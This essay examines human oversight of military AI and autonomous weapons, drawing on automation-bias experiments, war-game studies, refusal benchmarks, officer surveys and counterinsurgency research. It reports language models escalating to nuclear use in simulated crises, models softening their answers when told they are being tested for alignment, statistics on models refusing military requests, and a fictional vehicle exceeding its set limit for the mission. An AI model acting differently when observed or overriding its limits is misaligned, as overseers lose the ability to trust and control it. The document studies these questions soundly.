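| Correct machine answers overruled (rough estimate) | 12% | 38% |

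Bad advice misled the cadets less than half as often as it misled the civilians. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI, and attitudes toward it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials. This may not reflect strong distrust of the machine, because the figure seems to include many rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer and there was no reason to switch. If 236 cadets each complete five easy rounds and four of the nine conditions include AI advice, about 524 trials would include it, close to the 516 analyzed. Kahn and colleagues caution that the measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own judgment.

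The last two rows of the table combine these counts with the practice scores. If cadets start out right in 77% of rounds, and wrong advice leads them to give up a right answer in 8% of rounds, they end up right in about 69% of the rounds with wrong advice. Correct advice led them to fix a wrong first answer in about 11% of rounds, which leaves them wrong in about 12% of the rounds with correct advice. These estimates are probably too favorable to both groups, because the practice rounds had no time limit and showed the aircraft clearly.

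Putting these estimates into the break-even rule in place of assumed values shows that the value of an approval step depends heavily on who does the approving. The calculation again assumes that the machine would fire on 2% of non-hostile tracks and that both kinds of error are equally bad, and it ignores any harm from delay. A cadet's review is worth keeping if fewer than about 10% of tracks are hostile, but a civilian's only if fewer than about 2% are. If a wrongful shot is instead ten times as bad as letting a hostile track through, the limits rise to about 53% for the cadet and 15% for the civilian.

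Even the cadets are an imperfect stand-in for soldiers at war. They were volunteers who looked at pictures for a little course credit, with no lives at stake. The civilians had taken the survey three years earlier, before chatbots were common, and comparing the two groups can't show that military training caused the difference. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They want similar tests of sergeants and more senior officers, who might do better or worse.

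The task probably makes reviewers look better than they would be in a command post. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer approving a list of targets usually sees the machine's answer first. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A military would want to field an accurate system, so its reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors than the cadets did.

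### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as leaders of invented nations while another model described the consequences of their choices. All five escalated, according to Fujimoto and Benz. The models chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behavior in 12 newer models. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis that had no nuclear options. The models were more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by changes to the scenario.

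In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, over 329 turns in total. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose simultaneously from about 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

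At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full nuclear war happened only three times, and in two of them the accident rule turned a lesser attack into the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 escalated much more in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight. Payne suggests that its safety training had set a high threshold for escalation, which it could cross when facing certain defeat.

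GPT-5.2 won only after it became more aggressive, but this is weak evidence that restraint loses in a real conflict. Every game had a winner, even after a full nuclear exchange, so the game rewarded behavior that could destroy a real country. The deadline set the game's last turn and did not shorten the time to think, so the result doesn't show what happens when models must decide faster. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which makes their effect hard to isolate. Each model also played so few games that a handful of different outcomes would change the percentages considerably.

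Models look much less warlike when they make one decision at a time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but none used them in more than 2%.

Repetition could explain part of the gap between the two studies. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and both players made a decision each turn. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, almost half of such games would include it. The rest probably comes from the scenarios, the range of options and each player responding to an opponent that was also escalating.

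Jensen and colleagues also found that models often gave different answers to the same prompt. They put each prompt to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States, although Jensen and colleagues note that real countries' nuclear policies may justify some of the difference. They had no human answers for comparison, so their results can't show whether officers would have been more consistent.

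### When the model is told that it is being tested

Tests are a poor guide to how models will behave in combat if models behave differently during a test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, most of them newer than Payne's, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The 32 scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. In half of the 12,800 trials, the prompt began with an extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values".

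That sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped from about 27 to almost zero. The chance of success was the most influential factor for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths were the most influential for 12 with it. Most of the change came from the models giving less weight to success and public support, and on average they did not give clearly more weight to civilian deaths.

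Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and few real tests make their purpose so explicit. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that a model that shows restraint in a test will show the same restraint in a command post. Conversely, a model might escalate more readily when it treats a crisis as a game than when it believes the crisis is real.

The hardware a military uses may also affect how well its models follow the law. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, and many of the scenarios involved legal dilemmas such as human shields. The leading commercial models mostly kept to the law of armed conflict, but models small enough to run on battlefield equipment had violation rates approaching 70%. Reasoning step by step before answering reduced violations, while missing information and heavy compression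 made performance much worse.

These findings complicate the case for letting a language model take over when jamming cuts the link to a human. A drone or forward unit that has lost its connection can't reach a large model in a data center either, so it has to use a model small enough to run on its own hardware. A force that skips the model's reasoning to save seconds may also get more unlawful recommendations. However, Li and colleagues tested language models on tactical planning from written descriptions, not the image-recognition software that guides most drones.

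### How often models refuse military requests

A model's refusals may delay its users, but they are a poor measure of its restraint in a crisis. GPT-5.2 refused 95% of the questions in a test by EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military language models, yet it used nuclear weapons in all of its deadline games.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes that test. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might ask. The 31 general-purpose models refused between 25.8% and 98.2% of them. Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4 each refused about 45%. Some models also deflected, for example by giving a vague answer, in up to 21% of cases. The company reports that it reduced refusals in one of its own models with a small loss of accuracy on other military tasks.

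These refusal rates are evidence of a problem, but they greatly overstate how often a typical military user would be refused. The veterans were asked for questions that a model might treat as unsafe, so the list leaves out most routine work. If one request in fifty resembled the questions on the list, a model that refused 45% of those would refuse less than 1% of all requests. EdgeRunner also has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models don't suit soldiers, though one of its own models refused 97% of the questions.

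In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and no model refused more than 1.7% of them. This test probably errs in the other direction, understating refusals, because the researchers had screened the questions to avoid violent content. DeepSeek R1, which was included in both tests, refused 25.8% of the veterans' questions, the lowest rate among the general-purpose models, but 1.3% of the questions in ARMOR 2025, the second-highest rate there. The refusal rate evidently depends at least as much on the questions as on the model.

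In ARMOR 2025, models answered wrongly much more often than they refused. Qwen 3 Next 80B, which refused most often, declined 1.7% of the questions but got about 16% wrong. A user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere, but a confident mistake about who may be attacked comes with no such warning. Johns and colleagues still warn that even rare refusals can matter, because they tend to concern high-stakes subjects such as when troops may engage. Some models seemed to react to ordinary military terms like "hostile intent".

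Neither test measured how long a refusal delays anyone or how often the delay matters. To find out, a military would have to examine its own records of requests, refusals and what users did next. It would also have to test the model versions it uses, since a model supplied under a defense contract may have different instructions and filters from the public one.

### Should militaries drop weak checks or improve them?

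Some critics of human approval argue that a nominal check is worse than none, because it catches few errors but can lead commanders and engineers to believe that someone else is preventing mistakes. Kahn (2025) comes close to this view in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, writing that relying on a human in the loop "engenders a false sense of security". Kahn adds that human control can cause accidents. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, for example, an F/A-18 pilot keeps both hands off the control stick because the flight computer handles the launch more safely.

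*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how a human check can come to exist in name only. As a system performs well, its users question it less, and the system increasingly determines which information they see. If commanders then judge the results of a strike from the same data that led to it, they may never learn about the mistakes. The article offers no measurements, but the process is consistent with the finding that people make more automation-bias errors with reliable machines. The article also contains an example of false security, the incorrect claim that Directive 3000.09 mandates human involvement in all engagements.

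If engineers test a machine less carefully because they are counting on a human reviewer, more errors can get through than with thorough testing and no reviewer. For a reviewer who catches 10% of errors, this happens if the machine's error rate rises by more than about 11%. For one who catches 69%, as estimated for the cadets, the error rate would have to more than triple. The argument is therefore plausible for a reviewer who approves almost everything, but weak for a competent one.

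Even where the argument is right, it doesn't follow that a military should remove the check. Removing a reviewer who catches 10% of errors saves time but lets those errors through. Safety improves only if the military then tests the system more thoroughly or limits where it can be used. This is easier for the catapult than for identifying targets in a war, because engineers can test the same short maneuver many times and no enemy is trying to fool the computer.

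The experiments give some reason to think that militaries can improve weak checks. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the matched civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which the best designs made users verify the machine's output independently, while simple explanations of that output sometimes increased misplaced trust. A military could apply this by having reviewers record their own identification before seeing the machine's, which might take a few seconds, or by mixing known errors into training exercises, which would take no time in battle.

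Better training for reviewers won't help if their orders are the problem. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that reviewers in Gaza had only seconds per target were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, a more skeptical analyst would still have had to approve targets under the same loose standard unless commanders changed it.

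Improving the reviewer also doesn't help when approval takes too long, as it can for a ship facing a supersonic missile. Supervised automatic fire is better in that case, but the experiments offer little support for extending it to slower decisions, such as planning a strike or responding to a crisis, where language models are most likely to be involved.

Software could do part of the checking for those decisions. A staff could put the same question to a model five times, which would take seconds, and send any disagreement to a person. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, this would have flagged more than half of the escalation prompts. But it would not catch a model that makes the same bad recommendation every time. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the escalation scenarios, and it also chose to use nuclear weapons more often than any other model.

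## What commanders and officers say they want from autonomous weapons

Officers have a professional reason to keep some constraints on autonomous weapons, even though they have more to lose than most people if their side is too slow. A commander is responsible for what a unit does, including what its machines do, and has to fit every weapon into a plan with infantry, artillery and aircraft. Both are hard to do with a weapon that may act unexpectedly.

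Predictability is how well people can tell in advance what a weapon will do in a given situation. Reliability is how often it does its job, and controllability is whether people can redirect or stop it in time. A weapon can have one of these properties without the others. A land mine is predictable and reliable because it explodes when someone steps on it, but nobody can redirect or stop it. A drone that usually finds the right target is reliable, but it isn't very predictable if no one can foresee the situations in which it makes mistakes.

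### What an unpredictable weapon costs its own side

Suppose a brigade sends 20 loitering munitions to destroy artillery in a 4 km by 4 km wood. An infantry company will then attack the wood on foot, moving at 5 km per hour. The brigade can choose between two models that hit their targets equally often and need no human approval. Model A never strays more than 500 meters outside its assigned area and always shuts down after 30 minutes. Model B may stray up to 3 km, and its timer sometimes fails, so it keeps searching for targets until its battery runs out after 90 minutes. The commander has to plan for each model's worst case.

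| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Area the brigade must keep clear | 25 km² | 100 km² |
| Time it must stay clear | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Company's walk to the wood afterward | 6 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Company reaches the wood after | 36 minutes | 126 minutes |

With Model B, the brigade's helicopters and reconnaissance drones lose four times as much airspace for three times as long. A platoon guarding a road 2 km from the wood has to abandon the road. The company arrives 90 minutes later, which gives the enemy time to bring up reinforcements. An officer who took 30 seconds to approve each of the 20 attacks would spend ten minutes in all. A brigade that dropped its approval step in order to use Model B would lose far more time than it saved.

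The example supports predictability rather than an approval step, since Model A also fires without approval. An approval step can even make planning harder if one officer answers in ten seconds and another in ten minutes. Model B's disadvantage also depends on who is nearby. It would displace no friendly troops if used against an airfield 200 km behind enemy lines.

### Surveys of officers and cadets

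*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports the most detailed survey of serving officers, conducted in October 2023 among students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The US military draws its generals and admirals from the ranks of these senior officers. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the Army was using in a large war against an equal opponent. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the system's autonomy and precision, how many civilians died and which other countries had the system. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to values from 0 to 1.

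| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared human and machine control | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |
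| An adversary also has the technology | No clear effect |

Average trust among the officers was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that kept some human control. But the officers did not want as much human control as possible, since they trusted manually operated systems less than those that mixed human and machine control. Combining full autonomy with strikes lowered trust by 0.12. One officer wrote, "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision."

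These officers were wary of full autonomy but did not reject it outright, and their average rating for fully autonomous systems was above the middle of the scale. If the effects add up, raising precision from moderate to maximum would more than offset the loss of human control. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. Such an officer objects to autonomy partly because the systems could make errors, so better technology could weaken the objection.

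Officers trusted a system more when it saved more American soldiers, but the survey does not show that they wanted more autonomy for that reason. Rivals' adoption made no clear difference among the officers. Some felt less confident when China had the technology, and one reasoned that China might also have developed ways to counter it. This fits poorly with the speed argument, which treats a rival's adoption as the main reason to follow. Officers are sometimes said to accept autonomous weapons more readily when the weapons protect their troops or when rivals have them, but Lushenko traces both findings to a 2016 study of public opinion.

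The sample was small. *Trust but Verify*, an earlier summary of the results from Modern War Institute, reports nearly 100 usable responses from officers who were easy to reach and do not represent the whole military. The survey also measured trust, which is different from willingness to use a weapon. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve systems they don't trust. An officer with doubts may still field a weapon because superiors want it or because nothing better is available.

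Lushenko and Sparrow found in 2024 that US cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed machines than in teams where machines directed people. Galliott and Wyatt surveyed cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2019 about deploying alongside autonomous weapons and found that the setting in which the cadets would use the weapons affected their trust. Miron and colleagues found in 2025 that senior British officers weighed largely the same considerations as the Americans.

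### Two views of human judgment

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, defends human judgment by recounting his own mistake. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he describes a firefight in the Khowst mountains in August 2009. His platoon had been fighting for 20 hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. He authorized them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that it was "my decision and my responsibility".

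This story gives at least as much reason to doubt that human approval improves accuracy as to believe it. Like the captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, Ramos approved a shot because he had wrong information. He acknowledges that software comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome.

Ramos instead bases his case for keeping a person in charge on responsibility and on reading intentions. He writes that a child crouched by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, but argues that AI cannot replace human judgment in close ground combat. Tests could confirm or refute that claim, and image-interpretation software keeps improving, but his point about responsibility does not depend on how good the software gets.

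Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, doubt that human control can survive a fast, large war. Their essay, *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, takes its title from a television comedy in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they hide the chocolates they can't wrap. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt sped up again.

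The professors argue that officers who face too many decisions will improvise in similar ways. They may approve recommendations in bundles without knowing what each bundle contains, accept whatever the machine proposes, or change its settings without permission, for example to let it handle more decisions alone. The military could still claim to have a human in the loop, but this would be at best an "illusion of human control".

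The essay describes a plausible mechanism but does not measure how often it occurs. It also assumes that the people making decisions cannot slow the pace. That may be true when an enemy attacks with masses of drones, but it fits the essay's own example poorly. Hill and Gerras quote the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target that Lavender had marked. The officer's own army set that pace and could have allowed more time to check the names.

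If a unit secretly changed a system's settings, a neighboring unit that had planned around the official ones would no longer know what the system might do. Even a commander who wants human control therefore has a reason to prefer an openly automatic mode with fixed limits over an approval step that overworked staff quietly bypass.

### From human control to human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, four Australia-based researchers respond to this problem by proposing a different standard. "Meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates over arms control, has no agreed definition. The researchers list four elements that most versions share:

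- Operators have enough training and information to make sound decisions.
- They can intervene, with enough time to understand what is happening.
- Developers have tested the system enough to show that it is predictable and reliable.
- Someone is accountable throughout the system's life.

The researchers object mainly to the second element. They argue that the military loses much of the benefit of autonomy if a person must always be ready to step in, and that the arrangement fails when the enemy jams the communications link.

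They would replace control of autonomous weapons with command, modeled on mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. A leader tells subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, then leaves them to decide how. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed that commanders set out in advance what a system may do in various situations, much as patients leave instructions for future medical care.

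The researchers illustrate their version with a fictional evacuation. Enemy air defenses prevent an aircraft from collecting a badly wounded soldier, so the commander sends the soldier to a field hospital on an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle proposes three routes, and the commander chooses one partly covered by trees. Its orders are to put concealment before speed, to report if the risk of detection rises too far, and to notify the commander with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time.

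On the way, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2% to 3% and is within its authority. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without an answer. The commander learns of this partway through and approves.

The researchers present the detour as good initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is. But the vehicle exceeded a limit because doing so would advance the mission, which is what behavioral constraints are meant to prevent. If an armed vehicle followed the same principle, its limits would loosen whenever the enemy jammed its radio. Directive 3000.09 instead requires a weapon that cannot stay within its limits to break off or get further input. Devitt's advance instructions would fit weapons better if they stated which limits a machine may never exceed.

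The proposal also gives up some predictability. The researchers say it may be impossible to predict everything such a machine will do, so they would have designers shape its constraints and preferences instead. A planner can accept not knowing which route a vehicle will take, just as the brigade in the earlier example does not need to know which gun Model A will hit first, but still needs firm limits on where and when the vehicle operates. The researchers also say that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, does not apply to machines. A commander can gain confidence in a machine through experience, but the machine cannot share the commander's understanding of why a limit matters.

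### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The US military is now building a headquarters that could put such ideas into practice. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the forces. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", and that the military departments will create new career fields for specialists in autonomy. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It is separate from the smaller organization with a similar name that U.S. Southern Command announced in April (*SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

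Hegseth's reasons for creating the new command concern the speed of buying weapons more than the speed of firing them. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." Owen West, who took leave as head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, lead Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command. They wrote in an open letter that "urgency does not excuse imprecision" (*Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026), but they will measure success by how fast a problem in the field gets a solution that the military can produce at scale.

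*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the latest details, from a 30 November memo that Vincent obtained. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command operating at a basic level by 1 October. A new combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. The command's approved mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by rapidly building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities".

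Neither the announcement nor the memo, as reported, contains rules on human approval, supervision or who may switch a weapon to automatic fire. The new command would not by itself exempt anyone from Directive 3000.09. It could make weapons more or less predictable. Hegseth wants to move purchasing decisions closer to frontline units, which have good reason to reject a drone that endangers them. Specialists who spend their careers with these systems should also learn how they behave. But a unit that receives new software every few weeks may never learn what its current version will do.

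### Whether the demand for control survives heavy losses

The war-college officers answered their survey in peacetime, and Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. Some of their answers suggest that losses would change their views. One officer was willing to accept civilian casualties if a system saved at least as many American soldiers. More systems would meet that standard in a war that was killing thousands of Americans.

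Danger can also make soldiers want a person closer to the weapon. In a 2019 study that Lushenko cites, Macdonald and Schneider found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to uncrewed ones when ground troops were under fire. The study compared aircraft with and without a pilot aboard, so it is only indirect evidence about weapons that choose their own targets.

The history of Patriot suggests that demand for human approval depends on what causes the losses. Demand fell under the threat from Iraqi missiles in 1991 and rose after the friendly-fire deaths of 2003.

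Ukraine is the hardest test of whether commanders want to keep control over weapons, because its army is short of soldiers and has suffered heavy losses for years. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in 2024. Yet full autonomy was rare in Ukraine in 2026. The technology may not have been good or cheap enough for wider use, so its rarity doesn't prove that Ukrainian commanders insist on control.

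The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the Bakhmut attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. No one approved the individual targets, but people chose the place and time, which lets a commander keep friendly troops away. Heavy losses are therefore likely to make commanders stop requiring approval for each shot before they stop demanding predictable limits, because a weapon that strikes outside its limits adds to the losses.

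Limits on where and when a weapon can operate protect civilians only if no civilians are in the area. Commanders taking heavy losses have a strong reason of their own to keep the limits that protect their troops, but a weaker one to keep the checks that mainly protect civilians. Those checks are more likely to be removed, even though civilian deaths lowered the war-college officers' trust more than any other feature in the survey.

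## Historical studies of whether lawful conduct helps win wars

Commanders would have a stronger reason to keep the checks that protect civilians if those checks also helped them win. Defenders of the law of armed conflict often claim that they do, and the claim rests on four mechanisms:

- Civilians give information to soldiers who treat them well.
- Enemy soldiers surrender sooner to an army that spares its prisoners.
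- An enemy shows more restraint toward a side that shows restraint itself.
- Voters keep supporting a war that their forces fight decently.

Researchers have studied the first mechanism most closely, largely with data from wars against insurgents. They usually count civilian deaths rather than violations of the law. These counts can differ because the law permits some accidental deaths and an unlawful attack may hit nobody. The results are therefore relevant to any constraint that prevents civilian deaths, including one the law doesn't require.

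### Civilian deaths and informers in Iraq and Afghanistan

Insurgents depend on their neighbors' silence. A man who buries a roadside bomb will probably fail if a witness calls the nearest patrol, but fewer people may call if that patrol has just killed a local family.

Condra and Shapiro (2012), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, tested this idea with weekly records from Iraq's 104 districts between February 2004 and February 2009, covering almost 169,000 attacks. Because chance largely determines whether a stray bullet or piece of shrapnel hits a bystander, they treated civilian deaths as roughly random after adjusting for how violent a district already was. Insurgent attacks rose after Coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians.

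The size of the rise is much less certain. When Condra and Shapiro compared districts with similar recent histories of violence, each civilian killed by the Coalition predicted 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 residents in the following week. A typical incident killed two people, so it predicted about 0.9 extra attacks in an average district of 277,000 residents. But in their main regression the figure was only 0.0027, or about one extra attack for every 67 incidents. They acknowledge that the two methods used different samples and gave different results.

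The gap between the two estimates matters to anyone deciding whether reviewing strikes is worth the delay. Suppose that six of every 100 strikes in such a district each kill two civilians, and that a reviewer prevents three of them. If the larger estimate is right, the reviewer's own side suffers nearly three fewer attacks, which might justify the delay even if a few insurgents escape. If the smaller one is right, the military benefit is close to zero, and the review has to be justified by the law and the civilian lives it saves.

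The pattern of attacks supports the explanation about informers. After the Coalition killed civilians, insurgents carried out more shootings and roadside bombings, which neighbors can report, but fewer attacks with rockets and similar long-range weapons. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) adds more direct evidence from declassified records of tips to Coalition forces in Iraq. The number of tips fell after government forces accidentally killed civilians.

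Afghanistan may have been different. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) found that civilian deaths there led to more violence in the same area, but only after a delay. That fits the gradual recruitment of angry relatives better than a sudden loss of tips. They found no similar reaction in Iraq, although two of them reported one there in a study two years later.

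Jacob Shapiro, who worked on all three studies, argued that protecting Afghan civilians also protected American troops. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, quoted him as saying that avoiding two incidents with civilian casualties meant one fewer attack in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. In Helmand Province, avoiding ten such incidents meant six fewer attacks and one fewer American casualty.

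Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, studied attitudes rather than attacks, surveying people in 204 Afghan villages in the heart of the Taliban insurgency. Because an honest answer about the Taliban could be dangerous there, they used an endorsement experiment, in which researchers ask about a policy and tell some respondents, chosen at random, that a particular armed group supports it. If those respondents approve of the policy less than the others do, they probably dislike the group.

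Lyall and colleagues found that villagers whom the NATO-led force had harmed supported it less and the Taliban more. Harm by the Taliban did not bring the foreign force a matching gain in support. A foreign army may therefore lose support through its own mistakes without gaining support from its enemy's.

### Bombing in Vietnam

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, asked whether bombing helped the South Vietnamese government control its villages. They combined records of where almost every bomb load fell with repeated assessments of who controlled each of more than 10,000 hamlets. Over the six months they examined, heavier bombing increased control by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents.

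American aircraft may have bombed places where the Viet Cong were already gaining ground. Kocher and colleagues used several statistical methods to rule this out, but Dell and Querubin (2016), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, found a neater test. The US military used an algorithm to help choose which populated places to bomb. It combined the answers to 169 questions into a security score from 1 to 5, which the military then rounded to the nearest whole number. Hamlets that scored 2.49 and 2.51 were almost equally secure, but they received different ratings and so had different chances of being targeted.

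Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on either side of such thresholds and found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. They also compared neighboring military regions that followed different strategies. The strategy that emphasized overwhelming firepower plausibly caused more insurgent attacks and worse attitudes toward the United States.

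Kocher and colleagues explain the backlash by distinguishing selective violence, which targets individuals suspected of helping the enemy, from indiscriminate violence, which targets everyone in a place. Villagers who face selective violence can stay safer by refusing to help the insurgents. If bombs fall on helpers and bystanders alike, refusing doesn't make them safer, and joining the insurgents may offer some protection.

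Military software that identified insurgents more accurately than people do would make violence more selective, even with less human review. A target list with many wrong names, like the one Lavender reportedly produced in Gaza, would make it less selective.

### Shelling in Chechnya

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Russia's second war in Chechnya. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, studied 159 artillery strikes on or near populated places between 2000 and 2005. About 71% came from a base that fired at random times and places to disrupt insurgents' movements. The rest came from a base where soldiers fired mainly because they were drunk or made mistakes. Neither pattern depended much on a village's size, terrain or poverty, so the choice of villages was close to random.

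Lyall matched each shelled village with a similar unshelled one, accounting for recent insurgent attacks and Russian sweeps. He then compared the 90 days before each strike with the 90 days after it.

| | Attacks per village, 90 days before | Attacks per village, 90 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 |
| Similar villages not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 |

Attacks fell in both groups, but by about 0.5 more in the shelled villages, a reduction of 24%. Attacks in neighboring villages did not rise, so the insurgents had not simply moved there. They also did not seem to be waiting for a better moment to strike back, since the chance of a first attack was highest in the first two weeks and declined after that.

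Lyall suggests that shelling can turn villagers against insurgents who cannot protect them. Residents may defect to the government, form their own militias or petition the insurgents to stop. He estimates that the attacks that the shelling prevented would have killed about 71 soldiers and pro-Russian militiamen. The shelling killed at least 265 people, so Russian forces killed nearly four villagers for every soldier or militiaman they saved. Lyall calls such violence morally abhorrent and says it is rightly regarded as a war crime.

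His result rules out the claim that brutality always backfires, but it does not establish that brutality wins wars. He measured effects over only three months and had no villages for comparison where Russia had tried to win people's support instead. Kocher and colleagues add that a fall in attacks can be misleading, because insurgents who fully control a village have little need to fight there. They also suggest that the two insurgencies differed, in that Chechen fighters mostly organized village by village and may have had to listen to their neighbors, while the Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and outside support.

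Who won a war is also an unreliable guide to whether brutality helped. In *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), the political scientist Alexander Downes pointed to several wars won by the side that attacked civilians, including the Boer War, in which Britain held civilians in concentration camps and deprived the Boer fighters of support. He also found that states often start attacking civilians when a war drags on and losses mount. If a state resorts to atrocities because it is losing and then loses anyway, the atrocities look more counterproductive than they were. Victory doesn't show that atrocities helped either, since the state might have won without them.

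Commanders would also be most tempted to drop constraints on AI in the kind of desperation that Downes describes. If they did so only after a war had started going badly, researchers who later compared winners and losers could wrongly blame the defeat on that decision.

### Wars between large states

Most of these findings depend on insurgents hiding among civilians, so they apply only partly to a war between large armies. Warships can find enemy cruisers and satellites can spot tank columns without tips from civilians. Civilians still matter in occupied territory, where a resident can report which school the occupying army uses as a barracks. But they would have few opportunities to inform in an air and naval war far from populated land, so the evidence from Iraq and Vietnam gives little support for an approval step in such a war.

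Surrender should matter more in a large war, because whole units may decide to stop fighting. In the final weeks of the Second World War in Europe, many German soldiers tried to reach American or British lines to avoid Soviet captivity. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam have argued that enemy troops surrender more readily to democracies because they expect decent treatment. This effect is hard to isolate, since soldiers also surrender to armies that are winning, and a winning army can more easily feed its prisoners.

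A military using weapons that cannot recognize surrender would lose this advantage and risk killing people the law protects. In Ukraine, Russian soldiers have surrendered to drones whose pilots saw their gestures and led them toward Ukrainian lines. Unlike a ship's gun firing at a missile, an autonomous drone would need a reliable way to recognize and accept surrender, or commanders would have to keep it away from places where soldiers might give up.

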